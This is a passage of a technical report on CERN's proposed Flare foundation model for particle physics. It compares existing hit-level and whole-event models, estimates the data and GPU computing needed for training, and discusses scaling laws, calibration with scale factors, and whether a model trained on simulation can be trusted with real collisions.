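The other AlphaHits network comes closer to the goal of Flare's second phase. It has 12.45 million parameters and learned from 160,000 simulated events, all with a top-quark pair and half also with a Higgs boson. Caron and colleagues first trained the backbone to find tracks. They then added seven heads to the original two and trained everything together, so one pass through the network gives tracks, jets with flavour tags, missing momentum, leptons and the type of event.

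They compared it with Delphes, a fast simulation program. Delphes takes the true particles and blurs or drops them according to preset formulas, rather than reconstructing particles from hits. In the last row of the table, a Particle Transformer classifies the events using the objects from Delphes.

| Measure | AlphaHits, hits only | Delphes, tracks only | AlphaHits, hits and calorimeter | Delphes, tracks and calorimeter |
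|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets found | 83.0% | 61.7% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| False jets | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Spread of jet momentum (middle half) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Typical error in missing momentum | 20 GeV | 36 GeV | 14 GeV | 15 GeV |
| AUC for recognising events with a Higgs boson | 0.932 | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.924 |

A single small network can turn hits into a fairly good description of the event, but it measures jets less precisely than Delphes when both have calorimeter data. Its success at recognising Higgs events is also less impressive than it looks, because the Particle Transformer received only a yes-or-no tag for bottom jets and no muons.

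AlphaHits tags jets far less accurately than the tools in use at the LHC. Using hits alone, it identifies 77% of bottom jets but mistakes one in 38 light jets and one in 5 charm jets for bottom jets. In ATLAS simulation, ATLAS's GN2 identifies 70% of bottom jets and mistakes about one in 1,100 light jets and one in 46 charm jets for them. The differences in efficiency and samples are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. AlphaHits also trained on far fewer jets, and its results were still improving as Caron and colleagues added events.

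With hits alone, pretraining on tracks raised the AUC for Higgs events from 0.895 to 0.932. It also raised the tracking score from 0.45 to 0.81. However, the pretraining used the same 160,000 events as the later training, so the experiment doesn't test whether knowledge from broad data carries over to new processes.

Sharing the network between tasks also lowered the tracking score, from 0.89 before the other heads were added to 0.81 afterwards. A better method of grouping the hits raised these scores to 0.93 and 0.89, narrowing the gap. Flare would face the same trade-off with many more tasks, though a larger network might have enough capacity for all of them.

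### A frozen backbone for sPHENIX

The best test of pretraining on unlabelled hits comes from outside the LHC, from sPHENIX, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Its main tracking detector is a time projection chamber, a cylinder of gas in which charged particles leave trails of ionisation. *Track Finding and Particle Identification Performance with Particle Physics Foundation Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a network of nearly 200 million parameters, pretrained on points along such trails. The data came from about 10 million fully simulated proton collisions.

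The network uses Mamba instead of attention to reduce computation. Mamba reads the points in sequence and updates a running memory, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of points. During pretraining, the network learned to predict which nearby points come next. Li and colleagues then froze the pretrained network and trained one small network on top of it to find tracks and another to identify particles.

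For track finding, the specialised baseline was the experiment's conventional program, which links points in neighbouring layers and extends the chains with a Kalman filter. Both methods found nearly all tracks above about 1 GeV, but the pretrained network found many more below that. It was also much better at particles with so little momentum that they loop several times inside the chamber. The conventional program often treats the loops as separate tracks, while nearly all the pretrained network's tracks were correct.

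For particle identification, the baseline used the energy that a particle loses per centimetre of gas. Li and colleagues tested momenta between 0.8 and 1.2 GeV, where different particles lose similar amounts. The AUC for pions was 0.792 with the pretrained network and 0.774 with the baseline, and for kaons 0.684 and 0.676. Both methods identified protons almost perfectly. These gains are tiny. But the pretraining task involved only the positions of points, not energy loss, so the backbone must have kept information that the task didn't require.

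This is encouraging for Flare because a fixed backbone served two different tasks. But the study covers only one type of detector, and its collisions were at 200 GeV, compared with more than 13,000 GeV at the LHC. The largest improvement was also for slow, looping particles, which matter less in most LHC analyses.

### All detectors together, in cleaner collisions

One network already covers every step from detector hits to heavy particles, though not for proton collisions. Hart, Wong and colleagues (2026) present the Reconstruct Everything Model (REM) for the CLD detector in *Reconstruct Everything Everywhere All at Once*. REM takes hits from a full simulation of the tracker, both calorimeters and the muon system, with no tracks or clusters from other programs. It groups the hits into particles, which it identifies and measures. A further stage works out which particles came from the same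 W, Z or Higgs boson.

Hart and colleagues trained the hit-level part on 500,000 events. They report that REM finds particles with higher efficiency and purity than both conventional and machine-learned particle flow, and measures jet energies more precisely. REM takes about 30 milliseconds per event on one GPU. It keeps its intermediate tracks and clusters for physicists to inspect, which partly answers McKeown's objection that a single network is hard to validate.

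REM shows that merging the separate steps is possible and can improve the result. Electron-positron collisions are the easiest case. According to Caron and colleagues, they typically have a few thousand hits, compared with more than 100,000 at the HL-LHC. REM also learned reconstruction directly from labels, with later stages built on frozen earlier ones. Its developers don't describe it as a foundation model.

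### Would Flare be the first?

Taken literally, CERN's description of the planned model as "the first foundation model for collider physics" is wrong. Hallin calls OmniJet-α, which appeared in 2024, the first published cross-task foundation model for collider physics, and OmniLearn followed the same year. Even if CERN's phrase refers only to models for whole events, EveNet came earlier. Its developers released it in January 2026, nine months before CERN's announcement, and it meets Hallin's condition that pretraining must improve later tasks. Mokhtar and colleagues had also called MLPF a foundation model in June.

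The phrase could still become true in a more limited sense, as a comparison of the whole-event and hit-level models suggests:

| Model | Starts from | Pileup in training | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EveNet | jets, electrons and muons | none in pretraining | analysis |
| MLPF at CMS | tracks and clusters | 55–75 collisions, in some events | particle flow |
| Kakati and colleagues' models | tracks, clusters and cells of one jet | none | reconstruction and simulation |
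| AlphaHits tracker | tracker hits | about 200 collisions | tracking |
| AlphaHits with nine heads | tracker hits, optionally calorimeter data | none | reconstruction and event classification |
| sPHENIX model | points in one tracking detector | none mentioned | tracking and identification |
| REM | hits in all detectors | none | reconstruction up to W, Z and Higgs bosons |

None of these models combines signals from all parts of an LHC detector, realistic pileup and a wide range of tasks in one pretrained network. Flare would be the first if it did so. It could also be the first such model that an LHC experiment uses for its regular reconstruction, and if it really has 175 billion parameters, it would be by far the largest.

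Flare's size alone would not justify CERN's description, and its first phase will only add another jet model to the existing ones. The description therefore depends on the second phase starting from detector signals. If that phase starts from jets and leptons instead, it will produce a larger model of the same kind as EveNet.

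## How much data and computing would training take?

CERN plans to train Flare on billions of simulated collisions, and Duncombe reports 1 to 10 trillion tokens and a complexity similar to GPT-3's. If similar complexity means 175 billion parameters, as in GPT-3, one training run would take 3,000 modern GPUs between nine days and three months. Mistral has already trained a model on about that many GPUs. But research on jet taggers suggests that a much smaller network trained on more data would make better use of the same computing. The data may also be harder to get than the GPUs.

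### What would a trillion tokens contain?

One trillion tokens from one billion collisions would mean 1,000 tokens per collision. The amount of physics behind the total depends on what the team chooses as a token:

| Token | Assumed number | For 1 trillion tokens | For 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle in a jet | 50 per jet | 20 billion jets | 200 billion jets |
| Track or cluster, today's pileup | 5,000 per event | 200 million events | 2 billion events |
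| Tracker hit, no pileup | 2,500 per event | 400 million events | 4 billion events |
| Tracker hit, HL-LHC pileup | 100,000 per event | 10 million events | 100 million events |

A billion HL-LHC events would contain 100 trillion hits, ten times the upper figure. So if Flare trains on billions of collisions, its tokens are probably not single hits from events with full pileup. Tracks and clusters fit both public figures. Jets do too, since 20 billion jets might come from 4 to 10 billion collisions if each supplies two to five usable jets. These estimates count every token once, so the team would need less data if it went through the data several times and counted each pass.

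Existing training sets are smaller, but the largest is not far behind:

| Model | Training set | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaHits tracker | 7,830 events | 0.9 billion |
| EveNet | 350 million events | 3.5 billion, assuming ten objects per event |
| OmniLearn | 100 million jets | 4 billion |
| OmniLearned and ParticleViT | 1.06 billion jets | 50 billion |
| ATLAS's 86-million-parameter tagger | 7.7 billion jets | 330 billion |
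| GPT-3 | text | 300 billion |

*Towards a Foundation Model for Jet Physics* (Qu, 2025) presented P-JEPA, a jet model that has a 76-million-parameter encoder and used the same 100 million jets as OmniLearn. By contrast, ATLAS has already trained a network about 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3 on as many tokens as GPT-3 used. Flare's lower figure is only three times what ATLAS has used.

Storage would not be a problem. Uslu and colleagues store nine two-byte numbers per particle, so a trillion tokens, at one particle each, would fill 18 terabytes. If the model were trained on whole events, however, most tokens would come from pileup, so they would contain less information about rare processes than one might expect from their number.

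### From tokens to GPU-days

For each token, a network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. The total for training is therefore roughly

$$C = 6\,M\,T$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens. Hallin gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

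The rule leaves out the computation for attention. In a network as wide as GPT-3, attention adds about 7% for an event of 5,000 tokens, but far more if each token is a single hit.

*Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics* (Vigl, 2026) gives the speed of one Nvidia H200 as about $10^{20}$ operations a day. This is close to the chip's theoretical maximum, so the table assumes that training runs at 40% of that speed.

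| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | H200 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, for comparison | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 8,000 |
| Flare with GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 1 trillion | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | 26,000 |
| Flare with GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 10 trillion | $1 \times 10^{25}$ | 260,000 |
| Flare with GPT-3's total computing | 50 billion | 1 trillion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 8,000 |
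| Flare with GPT-3's total computing | 5 billion | 10 trillion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 8,000 |
| Flare with 1 billion parameters | 1 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 150 |

In a 2025 proposal, Wuchterl asked for 10 to 100 H100 or A100 chips for six months a year. An H100 computes about as fast as an H200, so 100 H100s would supply about 18,000 GPU-days a year. At that rate, training a GPT-3-sized Flare would take a year and a half on one trillion tokens and more than 14 years on ten trillion. With 10 chips, training on one trillion tokens would take 14 years.

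Assuming an H200 rents for 2.50 dollars an hour (prices vary), the two runs would cost about 1.6 million and 16 million dollars. CERN hoped for about 4 million francs a year for its entire AI plan. The estimate covers only the final run, and the team would need many smaller runs first to choose a design.

Pierini's "complexity like GPT-3" could, however, refer to total computing rather than 175 billion parameters. That would allow a network of 5 to 50 billion parameters, depending on the number of tokens. Flare could also use only some of its parameters for each token, like Mistral's largest third-generation model, which uses 41 billion of its 675 billion. Only the active parameters count in the formula, so a 175-billion-parameter Flare with the same active share would need about a sixteenth of the computing. A trillion tokens would then take 1,600 GPU-days, well within Wuchterl's upper request.

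### The ATLAS scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that physicists fit to many smaller training runs and use to predict the loss of larger ones. The first one for flavour taggers comes from *Carpe Datum*, a note that the ATLAS Collaboration posted on CERN's document server in January 2026. ATLAS trained transformers with 5,000 to 3 billion parameters on between 10,000 and 7.7 billion jets. Moneta reproduces the formula and its fitted values:

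$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{N^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of jets, and $L$ is the loss, which is higher when the tagger gives less probability to the correct flavour. The floor $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited jets, because some jets of different flavours look the same in the available inputs. ATLAS found a floor of 0.619, with $\alpha = 0.677$ and $\beta = 0.077$.

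Ten times as many parameters shrink the second term by 79%, but ten times as many jets shrink the third by only 16%. Enlarging a network therefore soon stops helping much, and the number of jets limits it from then on. Halving the third term would take about 8,000 times as many jets, though the uncertainty of the fit allows anything from 3,000 to 40,000 times.

The formula also gives the best split between a larger network and more jets for a fixed amount of computing, $C$. Giacalone reports that the best network size grows as $C^{0.10}$ and the best number of jets as $C^{0.90}$. With 1,000 times the computing, the best network would be twice as large and train on about 500 times as many jets.

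Such slow progress can still be worthwhile, because small changes in loss can produce large changes in background rejection. The 86-million-parameter tagger with which ATLAS tested its law is an example. Its training took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations on 160 A100 chips. *Carpe Datum* predicts roughly tenfold improvements from billion-parameter networks and trillions of jets. But one trillion jets would contain 43 trillion tokens, four times Flare's upper figure.

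Vigl illustrates the benefit of better tagging with a search for pairs of Higgs bosons that decay to four bottom quarks. The search's sensitivity grows roughly with the square of the tagger's efficiency. Raising the efficiency by 5% at the same background rejection would improve the sensitivity by 10%, as much as recording 20% more collisions.

### How large should the network be?

Later studies found that taggers improve predictably with scale, but they differ on how large the network should be. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to the 100 million jets of JetClass, and Uslu and colleagues fitted it to the billion jets of OmniLearned. *How to scale your HEP ML models*, from October 2026, again used ATLAS data, this time with about 11 billion jets.

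| Study | $\alpha$ (parameters) | $\beta$ (jets) | Floor | Best network size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpe Datum* | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.62 | $C^{0.10}$ |
| Vigl and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.32 | $C^{0.33}$ |
| Uslu and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.06 | below 0.2 | $C^{0.21}$ |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | – | – | too distant to measure | about $C^{0.5}$ |

(The floors are not comparable, because the networks had to distinguish different numbers of jet types.)

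The October study is the most favourable to large networks, concluding that with 1,000 times the computing, both the network and the dataset should grow about 32-fold. Its main improvement was adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of jets per step for every run. Vigl and colleagues had kept both fixed, which can make some networks look worse than they are. Language-model research went through a similar correction when a later study found that an influential early one had favoured the wrong balance between parameters and data.

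*How to scale your HEP ML models* finds that, for the ATLAS tagger, the balance between network size and data only becomes visible above a few hundred million jets. With fewer jets, the same small network can look best however much computing is used. Tests on small samples could therefore mislead Flare's developers.

Even the October result suggests a network much smaller than 175 billion parameters. Assuming that 86 million parameters and 7.7 billion jets are a good match, and that both should grow with the square root of the computing, the best choice for $10^{24}$ operations would be about 7 billion parameters and 600 billion jets, or 26 trillion tokens. With the same computing, a GPT-3-sized Flare would have 25 times as many parameters and train on a much smaller dataset.

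The formula from Uslu and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. Their 397-million-parameter network processed 3 billion jets and reached a loss of 0.76. Enlarging it to 175 billion parameters would reduce the loss to about 0.74. Training the original network on 20 billion jets, or about a trillion tokens, would reduce the loss to about 0.68. This extrapolation assumes that the loss is still far from its floor, but the formula did predict the loss of five larger networks to within 1%, at up to 113 times the computing of the runs used to fit it.

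In their tests, using a larger model helped only a little. Going from 16 million to 397 million parameters, with the same number of jets, improved top-quark rejection from 616 to 651 and quark–gluon rejection from 42.8 to 43.5. Uslu and colleagues suspect that a particle contains less information than a word, so a smaller network can learn it all, but they haven't tested this.

Flare's public figures look more like those of a language model. A common rule for language models is 20 tokens per parameter, which would give a 175-billion-parameter network 3.5 trillion tokens, within Flare's range. By contrast, ATLAS's 86-million-parameter tagger had about 3,800 tokens per parameter.

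There are still reasons to build a model larger than today's taggers. CERN expects training on 100 billion to a trillion jets to require networks with several billion parameters. Flare would also perform many tasks, and Vigl expects the earlier steps of reconstruction to keep improving up to larger scales than jet tagging does. We can't determine how large a network for whole events should be from a scaling law for tagging. Vigl and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the pretraining loss of a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics also falls steadily with size, data and computing, but nobody has published such a law for complete LHC events with pileup.

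More detailed inputs may help more than size. When Vigl and colleagues gave their network only the particles' momenta and directions, its loss could not fall below 0.74, however much data they used. Adding particle types and track displacements lowered that floor to 0.33. *How to scale your HEP ML models* also finds that lower-level inputs reduce the loss, while the rate of improvement stays nearly the same. These results support Flare's second phase better than the comparison with GPT-3 does.

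### Can simulation supply the collisions?

Physicists have to simulate their training data, whereas language-model developers collect most of their text. Vigl therefore counts the computing needed to produce each jet as well as the computing needed for training, and adds a further term for running the finished model. If each jet takes a lot of computing to simulate, it makes sense to train a larger network on fewer jets.

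Full simulation typically takes from under a minute to several minutes per collision on one processor core, depending on the detector and the process. At an assumed two minutes, one billion collisions would take 3,800 core-years, or two weeks on 100,000 cores. Ten billion would take four and a half months on the same cores. Reconstructing the collisions would take more time, and the experiments need the same computers for their own simulations.

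One trillion tokens would require 20 billion jets, which would come from 4 to 10 billion collisions under the earlier assumption about jets per collision. At an assumed two cents per core-hour, simulating those collisions would cost 3 to 7 million dollars, more than the GPU time for training a GPT-3-sized network on the jets. Simulating enough collisions for 200 billion jets would take 100,000 cores one and a half to four years.

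ATLAS already has a good part of the smaller amount. Its JetSet2 dataset of about 11 billion jets contains nearly half a trillion tokens and covers top quarks, Higgs bosons, tau leptons and ordinary multijet events. CMS also simulates billions of collisions a year, so the two experiments could probably supply a trillion jet tokens without much new simulation. Data for the second phase is harder to supply because files made for jet tagging contain tracks and particle-flow objects but not the original hits. The team would have to recover the hits from archived simulation or produce them again.

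The model could also train on the same jets several times. Vigl reports that repeating the data with ten times the computing can make a dataset as useful as one with up to three times as many jets. At that upper limit, JetSet2 would be equivalent to about 33 billion jets, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Beyond that point, the network starts to memorise its examples, which is why ATLAS had to stop training its 86-million-parameter tagger.

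Fast simulation could supply far more data, as it did for EveNet. Some programs speed up only the calorimeter simulation, usually the slowest part, which makes the whole simulation several times faster. Others, such as Delphes, are faster still but produce no realistic hits or showers, so a network can't learn reconstruction from their output.

Even for jets, fast simulation may be a poor substitute for full simulation. Vigl and colleagues found that taggers trained on fast simulation approach their performance limit at smaller scales than ATLAS's taggers do on full simulation. They suspect that the simplified simulation limits performance, in which case trillions of extra tokens from it would add little. Flare's developers could use fast simulation early in pretraining and full simulation at the end, but OmniLearn's results suggest that the benefit shrinks once tens of millions of fully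 simulated jets are available.

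## Can a model trained on simulation be trusted with real collisions?

Physicists already rely on networks trained on simulation, but only after measuring how those networks perform on recorded collisions. ATLAS and CMS correct their taggers for differences in performance between simulated and real collisions, and they would have to do the same with Flare. The correction works well for a single quantity, such as the efficiency of a bottom-jet tagger, but it would be much harder for the latent representation that Pierini told Duncombe could be the starting point of every analysis.

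### Where simulation goes wrong

Physicists can calculate quite precisely how two protons produce a pair of top quarks. They can only approximate the parton shower, in which quarks and gluons radiate more gluons, and they have no exact calculation of hadronisation, the step that turns quarks and gluons into hadrons. To simulate these two steps, generator programs use models whose settings physicists tune to match earlier measurements. Two common generators, Pythia and Herwig, use different models and produce somewhat different jets from the same top quark.

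The detector simulation adds its own errors. The real tracker may contain slightly more material than the simulated one, or hadron showers may spread more widely than Geant4 predicts. Radiation weakens the sensors over time, and some cells stop working. *Aspen Open Jets*, which uses recorded CMS data, shows several dead cells in its map of particle directions. A simulation can also be out of date. UParT v2's training sample included a tracker fault from the previous year, and the effect was visible in its jet energies.

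To simulate pileup, ATLAS overlays each simulated collision with extra ones from two generators, then weights the events so that the number of collisions per crossing matches the recorded data. The weighting corrects the amount of pileup, but not any errors in how the extra collisions are modeled.

A network trained on simulated collisions can learn the simulation's mistakes along with the real properties of bottom jets. Suppose bottom jets contain 15 charged particles on average in both simulation and reality, while light jets contain 10 in simulation but 12 in reality. The network will overestimate how strongly 13 particles indicate a bottom jet, and will accept too many light jets in real data. Larger networks may learn subtler mistakes, as the larger versions of OmniLearned probably did.

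### Scale factors

Correcting every badly simulated input would be impractical, according to *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS*. The experiments instead measure how often the finished tagger is right in real collisions. They select a sample of jets whose type they can establish without the tagger, find the share that passes, and divide it by the share in simulation. The result is called a scale factor:

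$$\text{SF} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{data}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}}$$

If 76% of bottom jets pass in data and 80% in simulation, the scale factor is 0.76/0.80 = 0.95. Each simulated bottom jet that passes counts as 0.95 jets, and each one that fails counts as 0.24/0.20 = 1.2. For 100 simulated bottom jets, the weighted counts are 80 × 0.95 = 76 passing and 20 × 1.2 = 24 failing, which match the data.

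The correction matters more when an analysis needs several tags. A search for pairs of Higgs bosons that decay to four bottom quarks might require four tags, so the correction factor would be $0.95^4 \approx 0.815$. If the uncorrected simulation predicts 1,000 signal events, physicists should expect about 815. Without the correction, they would conclude from the shortfall that the process is almost a fifth rarer than predicted.

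The scale factor also has an uncertainty. If the efficiency in data is 76 ± 1%, the factor is 0.95 ± 0.013. The same error affects all four tags, so the expected number becomes 815 ± 43. Physicists carry that uncertainty into the final result. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* notes that virtually every ATLAS and CMS analysis that relies on jet tagging applies scale factors, and that their uncertainties are often among the largest.

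ATLAS describes a full calibration of GN2 in *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026). It selected events from 2022 and 2023 with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets. Most of these events come from top-quark pairs. Even in the group with the most bottom jets, both jets are bottom jets in only about 58% of events, because radiation can also produce a jet. ATLAS therefore added three groups with more jets of other types, and fitted the mix of jet types together with GN2's efficiency at identifying bottom jets.

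The scale factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the jet's score and momentum. For the highest-scoring jets above 60 GeV, the total uncertainty was about 1%. The fit also uses simulation, which contributes part of the uncertainty, so ATLAS compared its standard samples with alternatives, including one that used Herwig instead of Pythia. *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026) provides a cross-check by measuring bottom and charm jets in a different selection of top-quark events.

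Electrons and muons have a simpler reference, the Z boson, whose known mass is 91.2 GeV. If the masses calculated from electron pairs in Z decays peak at 90.3 GeV, the measured energies are 1% too low.

An ordinary scale factor corrects only the share of simulated jets whose scores fall within a chosen range. In *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025), ATLAS adjusts the tagger's outputs for each simulated jet so that their whole distribution matches the one in real collision data. The method, optimal transport, finds the smallest overall adjustment that does this. Physicists can then choose their own thresholds without a new calibration for each. This would suit a model like Flare, whose outputs many analyses would use in different ways.

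### One model behind every analysis

Measurements at the LHC already share some errors, because a fault in the tracking software affects taggers, jet energies and missing momentum. If a single model like Flare did most of the reconstruction, more of the errors in different measurements would have the same cause.

Suppose two measurements of the same quantity each have a 4% statistical error and a 3% error from reconstruction. Their average has an error of 3.5% if all these errors are independent, but 4.1% if the reconstruction error is the same in both, because averaging doesn't reduce a shared error. CERN expects the HL-LHC to increase the number of collisions tenfold, which would reduce each statistical error to about 1.3%. The average would then have an error of 2.3% with independent reconstruction errors and 3.1% with a shared one, so shared errors will matter more as the data grows.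 An unnoticed shared error would be worse, because two wrong results could seem to confirm each other.

The experiments would have to repeat every calibration after retraining the backbone, which could take years. ATLAS's July 2026 paper on GN2 used data from no later than 2023, though its analysts probably had preliminary scale factors before publication. If the full process takes anything like that long, the experiments could not adopt a new version of Flare every year and would probably keep one version for several years, even after a better one became available.

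Faults would also be harder to trace. If the bottom-jet efficiency in data suddenly fell from 76% to 70%, physicists using the present software could compare data with simulation at each step, first the number of hits per track, then the track displacements, then the tagger's score. They would not have these intermediate results if Flare went straight from hits to jet types.

On the other hand, a shared model could get more scrutiny than any of today's networks. Many analyses would use it, so more people would notice its flaws, and one well-staffed team could calibrate it for everyone. Most of this advantage depends on a fixed backbone and a common set of heads. Each head would still need its own scale factors, because the efficiency measured for bottom jets can't be used for tau decays.

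The latent representation is the hardest part to calibrate because it is a list of a thousand learned numbers, none of which has a true value to check against. Physicists can check an electron's measured energy, for example, using the Z boson. They could compare the distribution of each learned number in data and simulation, but they would struggle to work out what caused a difference or how to correct it. They would probably have to calibrate the final output of each analysis separately.

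### Pretraining on recorded collisions

Pretraining on real collisions is one way to reduce the problem. In 2025, Wuchterl proposed using unlabelled data for this, expecting better performance after calibration, but CERN has announced only simulated training data for Flare.

*Aspen Open Jets* also argues that real data represents the physics more accurately than simulation does. But the benefit of pretraining OmniJet-α on 178 million real jets disappeared once the network was fine-tuned on more than about a million simulated jets, and for some jet properties the pretrained network then did slightly worse than one trained from scratch. OmniJet-α was also pretrained on real jets and then fine-tuned on simulated ones, whereas Flare would have to go from simulation to real collisions. The study is therefore good evidence that a network can learn useful things from real jets, but it doesn't test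 whether such a network makes fewer mistakes on real collisions.

Recorded data has biases too. Each of those 178 million jets came from an event that passed at least one of several triggers, and the mix of trigger thresholds may distort the distribution of the jets' momenta. The jets were also reconstructed by CMS's standard particle-flow program, so the network's training data included that program's errors.

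In *Scaling Particle-Level Foundation Models on Real Heavy-Ion Collision Data* (2026), Gonçalves, Flek and Schott extended the idea to whole events by pretraining networks on 75.5 million lead–lead collisions that CMS recorded in 2010. These collisions can produce far more particles than a single proton collision, so they are a useful test of crowded events. The networks learned to fill in the momenta and types of particles hidden from them, without labels from simulation. The abstract of their September talk lists particle identification, jet-energy correction and separating real jets from chance groups of particles as later tests, but gives no results.

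A model pretrained on real data would usually still need simulation to supply the labels for fine-tuning. A tagger could therefore learn from real jets first and then learn the wrong particle count from simulated ones. Real data should help most if the fine-tuning is short and changes the model little. Neither study compares scale factors with and without pretraining on real collisions, which would test this.

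### Training that depends less on one simulation

Physicists can also try to make a network less sensitive to the simulation's mistakes. One option, which CMS uses for UParT, is adversarial training, where the network learns from distorted inputs. If moving a track by a few thousandths of a millimetre makes the network mistake a light jet for a bottom jet, it learns to rely less on that track alone.

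Another option is to mix generators. If half the training jets come from Pythia and half from Herwig, a peculiarity of one generator becomes a less reliable clue. The re-simulation method RS3L could go further by pairing Pythia and Herwig versions of the same quark's jet and training the network to represent them alike.

However, a network that treats Pythia and Herwig jets alike can repeat any mistake that both programs make. Physicists often use the difference between the two programs to estimate the uncertainty. If training removes that difference but not the shared mistake, the estimate will be too small.

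A more complex network can be as reliable on real data as a simpler one. ATLAS found that GN2's improvement over the older tagger, DL1d, doesn't depend strongly on the choice of generator. Data and simulation agreed about as well for GN2 as for DL1d, even though GN2 works directly with individual tracks.

### EveNet finds a known particle in real data

Hsu and colleagues tested EveNet on muon pairs that CMS recorded in 2016. The model had been pretrained only on simulated events without pileup. The researchers looked for the upsilon, a particle made of a bottom quark and its antiquark that can decay to two muons. Physicists usually require such muons to be well separated from other particles, but this test used muons surrounded by hadrons, a setting in which many unrelated muon pairs hide the signal.

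The method resembled OmniLearned's search for the top quark. The researchers fine-tuned EveNet on 10,640 real events with muon-pair masses on either side of the upsilon's, and a boosted decision tree compared EveNet's artificial background with the 1,692 real events in between. Hsu and colleagues then gave more weight to the real events that looked least like background. The upsilon then appeared with a significance of 7.6 standard deviations, compared with 6.4 in an earlier published analysis and 1.5 for EveNet without pretraining. (Particle physicists usually require five for a discovery.)

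The researchers repeated the test on pairs of muons with the same charge, which an upsilon cannot produce, and found no signal. This makes it unlikely that the method created the peak. The pretrained network's artificial events also needed smaller corrections to make their masses and momenta consistent, typically about 12%, compared with 74% without pretraining.

The result shows that what a model learns from a simplified simulation can help it analyze real data. But EveNet had learned from real events before it generated the background, and the final classifier also trained on real events. The test is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a simulation-trained model would be when applied directly to recorded collisions, as Flare's reconstruction would be. CMS's comparison of particle-flow programs on real two-jet events is closer to that case, but it was small.

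### Uncertainty and interpretability

A network's confidence doesn't include the chance that its training data was wrong. If a well-trained tagger gives each jet in a simulated group a 90% chance of being a bottom jet, about nine in ten will be. Among real jets given the same 90%, it might be only eight in ten.

Physicists therefore change the inputs within their known uncertainties and see how much the result changes. Hsu and colleagues shifted jet energies in simulated events, typically by 1%. In the search for an exotic Higgs decay, the pretrained EveNet's sensitivity varied less than a third as much as that of the version trained from scratch, and in the top-quark entanglement measurement, its precision varied about a fifth as much. Pretraining seems to have made the network more stable, at least against errors that physicists know about and can describe with one number.

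Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested EveNet with large differences between simulation and data, and that it does not yet account fully for detector and theory uncertainties. Testing Flare in these ways would take more work if it started from hits. Analysts can shift the energy of a finished jet directly, but they would need to simulate the events again and run Flare on the new hits to study the effect of extra material in the tracker.

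Intermediate outputs can make a network easier to check. In simulated jets, GN2's extra head identifies 84% of the tracks that come from bottom-hadron decays, and 84% of the tracks it assigns to such decays do come from them. If the tracks it selected looked wrong in real data, physicists would have reason to distrust the jet's flavour score. But a correct list of tracks doesn't prove that the network used it to decide the flavour. EveNet's heads can give contradictory outputs because nothing in the training forces them to agree.

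CERN's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 requires physicists to validate the models they use in science and to understand how uncertain the results are. It requires interpretable results only for some uses, but calls explainability and physics-informed methods essential when the stakes are high. For mission-critical systems, strict validation, human oversight and clearly defined failure modes are non-negotiable. The strategy doesn't classify reconstruction software, but a model that every analysis depends on would surely count as high-stakes.

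The same strategy allows experimental projects to fail, as long as failure doesn't compromise safety or scientific integrity. CERN can therefore pursue Flare's risky second phase as research while requiring much stronger evidence before anyone uses it to produce results. Barman and colleagues, writing about Large Physics Models, a broader kind of model, argue that physicists should keep control of training data, architecture and evaluation so that the work remains reproducible and open to peer review. Because its partner is a company, CERN would need to secure access to all three in the final agreement.

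### Could Flare hide a new particle?

CERN wants Flare to flag unexpected signals, but it plans to train the model on collisions that physicists know how to simulate. An unknown neutral particle that decayed inside the calorimeter might leave a cluster without a track. A network trained to choose among MLPF's five particle types would have to call that cluster a photon or a neutral hadron, or discard it. Hits from a slow, heavy charged particle might arrive late and look like noise or pileup.

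Conventional software has similar weaknesses, such as CMS's rule that an electromagnetic calorimeter cluster without a track is a photon. But physicists can read that rule and work out when it will fail, whereas they would have to test Flare to find its weaknesses.

EveNet is somewhat reassuring because it was good at finding an exotic Higgs decay that was absent from its pretraining. However, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned it on labelled examples of that decay, whose final particles were ordinary bottom quarks in an unusual combination. A new kind of detector signal would be a harder test, but EveNet doesn't take detector signals as input.

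Flare's developers could widen the training data beyond known physics by adding many kinds of simulated new particles, including long-lived and slow ones. ATLAS already trains GN2 partly on jets from a hypothetical heavy particle called Z′, though mainly to give the network enough very energetic jets. Broader training would reduce the risk for signals that theorists have imagined, but it might not help with others.

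An anomaly detector trained on simulation has the opposite problem, because it may flag every real collision that the simulation models wrongly. If one real collision in a thousand looks odd because of simulation errors, and one in a million contains a new particle, the detector will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real signal. CMS's anomaly trigger and the OmniLearned and EveNet searches therefore all used recorded events to learn what ordinary collisions look like.

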